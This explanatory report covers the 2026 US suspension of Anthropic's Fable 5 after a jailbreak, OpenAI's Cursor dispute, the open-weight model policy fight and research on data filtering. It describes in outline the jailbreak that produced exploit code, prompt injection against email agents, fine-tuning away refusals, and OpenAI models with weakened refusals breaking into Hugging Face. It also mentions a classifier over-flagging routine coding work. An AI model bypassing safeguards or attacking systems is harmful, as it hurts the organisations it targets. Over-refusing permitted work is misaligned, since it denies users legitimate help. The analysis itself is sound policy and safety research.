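| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
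| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. It covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Most other details of the order come from Anthropic.

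*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American export control on a specific frontier model. Export controls can apply within the United States because the law may treat giving technology to a foreign national there as an export.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national* shows that the government's order covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic decided to suspend the models for Americans too. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address doesn't show whether an engineer in California is French or American. One customer's software may also send requests on behalf of thousands of employees whom Anthropic can't identify.

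Turning both models off was probably the only quick way for Anthropic to comply with the order. It might have kept them running for a few customers who could vouch for all their staff, but it would have had to find those customers and check their arrangements on a Friday evening, while breaking the order with every foreign user it missed.

### The disputed jailbreak

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

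If Anthropic is right, the marginal risk was close to zero, and the order denied foreigners help they could still get from a Chinese model. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The government could reasonably have worried that one bypass would lead to others, since Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5. But Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

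Nationality was also a poor measure of who might misuse the model. The order did not stop American criminals from using the alleged jailbreak, and it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the model the company needed to fix.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and said it would quickly report serious jailbreaks. It also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

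When customers regained access, the new classifier wrongly flagged more requests during routine coding and debugging, so the weaker Opus 4.8 answered more of them. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits. Some of Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because the government had so far approved it only for certain American organisations.

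Anthropic then proposed a way to score how serious a jailbreak is, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the four criteria is how much the jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, allow. Under this criterion, better open-weight models would make the same jailbreak of a closed model rate as less serious, because attackers would already have more capable tools.

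### GLM-5.2 arrives four days later

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline. The suspension could have affected how many people tried GLM-5.2, and perhaps its exact release date. But Nathan Lambert thinks Z.ai usually releases models within days of finishing them, so it might well have released GLM-5.2 that week anyway. The suspension can't have made GLM-5.2 more capable, because four days is far too short to train such a model.

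Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was still available, was a closer substitute for Fable 5 than GLM-5.2 was. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model released six months earlier, and Opus 4.8 was newer than that model. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so many of its users had probably been using Opus the week before and could go back to it. GLM-5.2's main commercial advantage was that neither Anthropic nor the US government could disable a downloaded copy.

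That mattered most to companies outside the United States. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A German manufacturer would still have depended on the US government's permission if it replaced Claude with an OpenAI model, but not if it ran an open-weight model on its own servers.

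The public evidence that customers acted on this is weak. The Hindustan Times report of users moving to Chinese models does not separate worries about the US government from the lower price. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every program that used Fable 5 and prepare to block it or send its requests elsewhere, but this does not show how many did so or whether they chose open models.

Usage data would be better evidence, but the timing makes it hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 came out in the same week that Fable 5 was suspended, and a popular new model usually attracts a burst of users who want to try it. A sharp rise in GLM-5.2's traffic would therefore not show how much of it came from former Fable users. Companies had also been moving towards Chinese models since about early 2025, so continued growth after June 2026 could have happened without the suspension.

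In at least one well-documented case, an organisation turned to GLM-5.2 that summer. Hugging Face used it to investigate the July break-in because closed models had refused the work. Fable 5 was available again by then, so its absence was not the reason.

Following the same customers over time would be a more convincing test. Price and curiosity would be less likely explanations if many customers had moved their regular work to an open-weight model in June, kept it there after 1 July, and said the suspension was the reason. A government contract requiring a model the buyer could run itself would also be good evidence if officials cited the suspension.

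### OpenAI gives Cursor notice

Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers choose between models from several companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026. In June it announced that it would buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock, and it completed the purchase in August, according to Reuters reporters Shah and Kalia.

On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, and that Cursor would not get new models such as Astra in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time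 to cancel after Cursor changed owners, and OpenAI chose the latest shutoff date allowed, which left developers 76 days to prepare.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw from Cursor. SpaceX was buying Cursor to compete with coding products such as OpenAI's Codex, and SpaceX and Cursor had been training a model together, according to Fortune (2026). The analyst firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex.

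Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by buying API access from OpenAI and entering their own key. But *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that some of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models that Cursor supplies itself. European law would not have helped much either. According to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (The Next Web, 2026), its rules on switching cloud services protect only customers who choose to leave a provider.

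OpenAI did not go through with the shutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in it and gave more of its users access to Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported that the deal included stronger protections for how customers use the models and their outputs.

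Those protections suggest that OpenAI was at least partly worried about misuse of its outputs, perhaps including distillation. But neither company published the terms, and OpenAI didn't explain why it had changed its mind. According to Clubic, TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI.

### Cursor had already turned to open weights

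Cursor had begun building on an open-weight model well before OpenAI's notice. In March 2026 it launched its coding model Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed the connection after users noticed references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into Kimi, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

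On Cursor's internal coding test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) put Composer 2's price at $1.50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus and $15 for GPT-5.4. Cursor designed the test and trained the model to work with its own software, so the score may not carry over to other tools. But Cursor, a customer of Anthropic and OpenAI, had apparently used downloadable weights to make a competitive product that it sold at a much lower price.

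The Decoder explains why Cursor needed its own model. Cursor bought models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with their programming tools, which they sold for a low flat rate. It therefore had little control over its costs, and its suppliers had a reason to favour their own products. Composer 2 is good evidence that dependence on closed developers can push a company towards open weights, but price and dependence were enough to push Cursor there before any supplier had cut it off.

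Cursor also relied on an outside host. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through the American host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. If Fireworks had withdrawn, Cursor could have moved the weights to another host, though it would have had to check the licence and set up its systems again.

Cursor may soon stop using Chinese weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, about the next version, Composer 2.5, reported that Cursor was training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware. Cursor may have built on an open-weight model only until it could afford to build its own.

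### What a business has to weigh

Developers also routinely withdraw closed models. OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-5 and o3 for removal from its API on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model automatically, which keeps a customer's software running but may change its answers and costs. Businesses can plan for a retirement because they know the date in advance, but Fable 5's users got no such warning.

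Suppose a company makes $1,000 a day more with a closed model than with the best open one, and $10,000 a day less with no model than with the open one. If the closed model is unavailable for 19 days, as Fable 5 was, the company gains $346,000 on the other 346 days of the year and loses $190,000 during the outage. It is still $156,000 ahead of a company that used only the open model. The open model would be the better choice if outages lasted more than about 33 days a year.

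The company does better still if it uses the closed model and keeps an open one as a backup. If it can switch to the open model within a day, the outage costs it only $10,000, which makes the backup worth $180,000 that year. If such an outage happens once every five years, the backup is worth $36,000 a year on average. It would often be worth less, because another closed model may be good enough, as Opus 4.8 was for many Fable users. It would be worth more to a foreign company that fears losing all American models at once.

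Hosting can easily cost more than that. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, so it needs at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus more memory for users' conversations. At an assumed $2 an hour per processor, 18 processors cost $864 a day, or about $315,000 a year, before paying anyone to maintain the system.

Anthropic lists *Claude Fable 5.2* at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A company that sends the model 50 million tokens a day and receives 10 million back would pay $800 a day. Below roughly that volume, running K3.1 Pro privately costs more than using the stronger closed model. At higher volumes, running K3.1 Pro may be cheaper if the processors can handle the load.

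A company that only wants a backup can avoid most of this expense. It can pay a hosting company per token, or store a copy of the weights and rent processors when it needs them. It can also choose a smaller model. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, fits on one processor, which costs $48 a day at the same assumed price. But the company still has to test the backup on its own work beforehand, because prompts and software that work with Claude may fail with another model. Greenberg Traurig warned that a switch may also require a new review of data handling and promises to customers.

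A company that runs its own model loses the provider's filters, monitoring and account checks. That may matter little for a tool that sorts invoices for ten trusted employees, but it matters far more for a public chatbot, or for an agent that reads incoming email and can send money, because a stranger could hide instructions in a message. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 followed such instructions far more often than leading American models did. The company would have to add and maintain its own protections, and that cost belongs in any comparison with using a provider's model.

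Some companies would be glad to avoid the provider's controls. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it says this policy has hurt it with customers. A law firm or hospital that can't accept the policy may prefer to run a weaker model on its own machines, even if it doesn't expect another suspension.

An American company that relies on a Chinese open-weight model still takes some political risk, since a US ban could make a working copy illegal to use.

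## Anthropic and OpenAI in the dispute over restricting open models, 2026

In July 2026 American officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and the leading developers came under pressure to take a side. OpenAI signed an industry letter opposing restrictions. Anthropic declined to sign and published its own proposals, which critics described as an indirect ban. In early December ordinary American businesses could still legally download Chinese models, though the Pentagon and its contractors faced limits that predated the dispute.

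### From Kimi K3 to Anthropic's statement

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, it was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Chinese models already processed roughly 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, so banning them could have disrupted many businesses.

On 20 July Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly tried to restrict foreign open models. PPC Land, a marketing news site, summarised the ideas they had considered:

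- The Commerce Department could put several Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office could issue a warning about Chinese developers.
- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
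- The Commerce Department could write new rules under its powers over domestic supply chains.

Officials who feared stifling innovation had blocked all of these. But some of those officials had since left, and K3's success strengthened the case for acting. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers that distilled American models (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*).

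The industry answered on Friday 24 July with a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, but not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Masnick thinks they reconsidered because news coverage had come to focus on their absence. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

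On 27 July Anthropic published a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

### What the signatories argued

The signatories argued that open weights let universities and small businesses use advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for routine work. A hospital could sort its letters with a small open model and pay for a frontier model only when a problem was hard. The signatories also expected more competition among hosts, chip makers and software companies, because many could sell services based on the same weights. Customers would also have more control, because they could keep their data and their customised model when they changed supplier.

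These claims are easy to support. Outside hosts had undercut DeepSeek's price for V4 Flash, and the suspension of Fable 5 had just shown that customers who depend on a single provider can lose access.

The safety argument is harder to judge. The signatories admitted that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. They also warned that outsiders can't always detect when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in supports the point about defenders. But the attacking models there were already running, so the case doesn't show that releasing a more capable model would help defenders more than attackers.

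The signatories compared open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. Hindustan Times objected that people can read source code line by line, but not weights.

The signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is risky if a harm counts as demonstrated only after someone has suffered it, because nobody can recall weights once they are released. If a laboratory test can also demonstrate a harm, the signatories were close to Amodei's position on testing.

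They defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction. They also asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing and to invest in shared datasets. They did not mention chip exports, which were Amodei's first concern.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government, probably China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. This worry applies whether or not the weights are public, since the most dangerous model may be one trained secretly for the Chinese army. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may increase that danger, but that barring American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because those businesses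 are unlikely to be the attackers.

He proposed instead that the United States stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with much of the letter. But he rejected the idea that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and deliver.

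### How the measures would affect different developers

**Chip controls** would hurt Chinese developers most directly. If a training run takes 10,000 processors three months, a developer with 5,000 needs about six months. The controls would not stop Chinese training completely, since Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times. An American start-up or university could still buy the same chips. But if it builds on Chinese weights, as Cursor did, it might have to wait longer for a better model to start from.

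**Action against distillation** would deprive Chinese developers of some training data. How much that matters depends on how much distillation contributes, which is still disputed. For everyone else, the effect depends on how lawmakers define the offence.

As introduced in the House in April, U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, covers unauthorised use of a closed American model to build or improve another model. It applies only if the user bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broke terms that forbid training on the outputs. It sets no minimum number of requests.

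If researchers at a German university trained a small model on 1,000 of Claude's answers, in breach of Anthropic's terms, the bill would apparently cover them, because it applies to any foreign entity that carries out such an "attack". An American start-up or university that did the same would not face the bill's sanctions, though Anthropic could close its account or sue.

Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the strongest legal claim against distillers in most cases. But terms of service don't bind people who never agreed to them, so the claim would be much weaker against a student who downloaded a public collection of Claude's answers.

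**Mandatory testing** would be harder for some start-ups than Amodei's wording suggests. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. But the exemption would depend on a model's capabilities, so start-ups such as Thinking Machines and Reflection AI might still have to test their best models. If the tests cost $5 million, a start-up with $50 million in the bank would spend a tenth of its money, while a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025% of that revenue.

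A university would rarely train such a model from scratch, but it could easily fine-tune one. A student who adapts Kimi K3.1 Pro to read medieval Latin has made a very capable model at little cost. Testing every such version would be impractical. But if lawmakers exempted them all, someone could use the exemption to publish a version fine-tuned not to refuse requests.

The United States can't make a Chinese developer submit its models for testing. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too. Without an agreement, Congress could bar American hosts from offering untested models, but attackers could still download them elsewhere. This restriction would be much like the ban on business use that Amodei considers useless.

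### When an open model fails the test

Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails. Developers of closed models can often add safeguards and try again, but developers of open models have fewer ways to fix the problem.

For example, suppose an open model and a closed one contain the same amount of knowledge about dangerous viruses, and without safeguards each would give useful help in 60% of attempts to get it. Regulators require both to keep that rate below 1%. The closed model's developer adds filters and account checks, which reduce its rate to 0.5%. The open model's developer trains it to refuse, so its rate is also 0.5% at release, but cheap fine-tuning returns it to 60%.

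If regulators test the open and closed models as released, both pass, but the test misses the main danger of publishing weights. If testers may change whatever a real attacker could change, only the open model fails. If they remove the safeguards from both, both fail, and nobody may sell the closed model even though its filters work. The same difficulty arose when Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals.

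Testing what a real attacker could do is the best way to measure a model's danger. But an open developer whose model fails such a test has few good options. It could try to remove the dangerous skill, although Moonshot's attempt with K3.1 Pro left most of it in place. It could keep the weights private and sell access, but it would then be a closed developer. Or it could delay release until comparable models were available, if regulators accepted marginal risk as a defence. Amodei hopes that research on modular training will make open models safer.

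Until someone finds safeguards that survive fine-tuning, a test with the same rules for everyone would in practice block the most dangerous open models and allow many equally capable closed ones. That is justified only if the closed models' protections work. Mishcon de Reya points out that OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for an internal test before the models broke into Hugging Face, and that OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. A fair test would therefore also have to examine how a developer uses its models internally and whether it can prevent theft of the weights.

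### Restriction by other means

Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt argued that Anthropic opposed a ban on open models but wanted to ban everything that makes them good. He sees distillation as learning from another model's results, not theft. He expects an open model to become basic infrastructure for software, as Linux did for the internet. He thinks restrictions would ensure that developers built that infrastructure on non-American models.

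His charge is strongest against mandatory testing, because of what happens to open models that fail. It is weaker against chip controls, which would slow a closed Chinese developer as much as an open one. DeepSeek's R1 suggests that a developer can make a very good open model mainly with its own reinforcement learning, so a crackdown on distillation would not necessarily stop developers from making good open models.

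Amodei answers the charge by saying that less capable models would be exempt. Mishcon de Reya thinks this is the right structure but says AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. A threshold fixed at the level of today's best closed model would exempt every open model now, but would start to cover them in about four to six months if open models stayed as far behind closed ones as they are today. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body modelled on the American financial industry's self-regulator, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board.

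### Who stood to gain

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source had also told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. Because no companies were named, this doesn't contradict Anthropic's denial.

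Anthropic had a commercial interest in restricting open models. It reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, and cheap open models threatened its premium prices. Chip controls and action against distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors and do it little harm. But Amodei opposed a ban on business use, even though he acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition.

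Critics also consider Anthropic a poor advocate for limits on distillation, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that Anthropic sells its models to the US government and its defence agencies, and concludes that Anthropic's argument about China is about which state has powerful AI. The firm accepts that this argument may be right as American policy, but doesn't consider it a safety argument.

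The letter's signatories also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells processors that companies need to run open models, and Amodei's proposed chip controls would close one of its markets. Microsoft rents out computing power, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Many of the other signatories build products on AI models and would benefit from lower prices.

OpenAI gave up very little by signing the letter. It had already released gpt-oss, and signing did not commit it to publishing anything stronger. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still depended on selling closed models.

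The companies' different decisions on whether to sign the open letter also made them look further apart than they were. Willison reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed another open letter on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

### SB 1047 and OpenAI's call for national rules

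The companies had disagreed about regulation before. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. If someone spent less than $10 million fine-tuning such a model, the original developer would still have been responsible for the new version. Meta and other supporters of open models feared that this would make them liable for what strangers did with downloaded weights.

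OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Anthropic first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators adopted some of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

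On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This was consistent with its 2024 preference for federal regulation and moved it closer to Anthropic. Anthropic had also shifted, from resisting enforcement before harm occurred to asking for mandatory testing before models are released.

### The legal position in December 2026

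Some of the restrictions are in force, but most are still proposals.

| Measure | What it covers | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for fiscal 2026, section 1532 | Use of DeepSeek and other covered AI by the Pentagon and its contractors | Law |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas data centres | Chips that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
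| NSTM-4 | Government action against foreign distillation | White House memorandum, not a law |
| H.R. 8283 | Sanctions for foreign distillers | Bill |
| H.R. 10670 | Federal procurement | Bill |
| Defence bill for fiscal 2027, section 1651 | Restrictions that reach derivative models | Bill |
| H.R. 10152 | Support for American open models | Bill |

Section 1532 became law in December 2025, seven months before the open-weights letter. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that it also covers AI from companies based in or under the influence of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Pentagon can grant waivers case by case, including for scientific research. The law firm Freshfields says the ban can also cover AI from companies in which High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, indirectly owns 20%.

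The White House's science office sent NSTM-4 to the heads of government departments on 23 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The memorandum alleges that foreign entities, mainly in China, use distillation to extract abilities from American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported that the government would share intelligence about these campaigns with American AI companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The memorandum also claims that distillers deliberately remove security protections, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic had made a weaker claim in February, that distilled models were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

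H.R. 8283 would turn some of this policy into law. The State Department would publish a list of "AI Model Extraction Attackers", officials would decide whether to add those listed to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets. These sanctions could also affect users of open weights. If Moonshot were sanctioned this way, for example, large American hosts could not sign the agreement they need to sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill, by 43 votes to 0 according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill does not appear to have gone further.

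Two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had meanwhile been investigating American companies that use Chinese models. They began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Cursor's maker, Anysphere, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). On 20 November they recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also wanted a national effort to develop American open models. Their report did not establish that the companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

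Section 1651 would also cover derivative models, which matters because so many products start from someone else's weights. Officials would have to decide whether a model like Composer 2, which began as Kimi K2.5 but got most of its training from Cursor, still counts as Chinese. A supplier might have to trace its model's history through several rounds of fine-tuning by different people.

The House passed its version of the 2027 defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that in late November lawmakers were still trying to add limits on chip exports and hoped to pass a final version by the end of the year.

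### Whether lobbying changed the result

In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 4 August, soon after the open-weights letter, the White House told American AI companies that open-weight models would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The letter's signatories could welcome the exemption, but the article called it a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory tests for both open and closed models.

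The letter may have helped, but there are other good explanations. Officials had blocked restrictions on open models before the letter, and Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, in less than two months. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also opposed heavy regulation and wanted to support American open models. OpenAI's influence is even harder to isolate, because it was one of more than 200 signatories.

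The signs that Anthropic and OpenAI influenced policy are clearer on distillation. NSTM-4 and H.R. 8283 came about two months after both companies made detailed accusations against Chinese developers. The bill would let officials infer a distillation attack from the volume of requests, their concentration on particular skills, coordinated accounts, and timing that matches another model's development. Anthropic had published evidence of all four kinds in February. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* relayed Bloomberg's description of the bill as Congress's first major step to address the worries of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The accusations by Anthropic and OpenAI probably shaped the bill, which has not become law.

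The best-documented lobbying on chip exports opposed Anthropic's position. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

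Policy moved towards Amodei's position in November, when the Commerce Department restricted the supply of computing power to Chinese companies through overseas data centres and members of Congress from both parties pushed for stricter export controls. But by then Nvidia faced a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of a customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that the scandal prompted the push in Congress, so it explains that push better than Anthropic's statement four months earlier does.

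## Safety methods for open models published by Anthropic and OpenAI

Mandatory testing would threaten open models less if their developers had safeguards that survived fine-tuning. Anthropic and OpenAI have published research and software that other developers can use for free. Some of it is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so that a model has little of it to reveal even after a user removes the refusals. The rest helps a company check or filter the model it runs, but doesn't stop someone who runs a model in order to misuse it.

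### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous text from the training data so that the model never learns from it. An attacker then has to teach the model a new subject, which takes far more data than teaching it to stop refusing.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They used a small language model to score every training document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. They also trained a comparison model on the same number of unfiltered documents.

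The unfiltered model scored 33.7% on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and the filtered model scored 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing, which Anthropic describes as a 33% reduction. The two models did about equally well on general knowledge, code and prose.

A drop of 2.9 points is small, and the unfiltered model had little of the relevant knowledge. Anthropic described the models only as medium-sized, and it did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can be fairly precise, but not that it would protect an open model.

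Chen and colleagues' work also showed how hard it is to choose a filter. Of the six methods they compared, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document worked best on AI-written test documents. This was too expensive to do for the whole training set, so they tried it as a second check on the small model's choices. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. A developer may therefore have to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

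### A test on open models

The same month, researchers at EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford published *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a study designed for open-weight models. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, aiming for models that knew little about subjects related to biological weapons.

Their filter first searched for suspicious terms, which another AI model had picked out of 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, selected which of the others to remove. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total.

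Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, the standard test of this knowledge, where random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

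They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models still substantially resisted this after 10,000 training steps. Other researchers had usually needed only a few hundred steps to break safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a business might do innocently, quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not make the filtered models more dangerous.

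The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $68 at an assumed $2 an hour for each, so it is a reasonable test of what an amateur could do. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with several million dollars, and there filtering hazardous biology from the training data seemed to make little difference. The two results are compatible, because gpt-oss had 17 times as many weights and could search the web, and the attacker was much stronger. Filtering may therefore hinder novices most, and they are also the people who would gain most from a model's help.

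O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often made the filtered models better at answering the dangerous questions. They suspect that the models learned enough biological vocabulary from the fake documents to guess well.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

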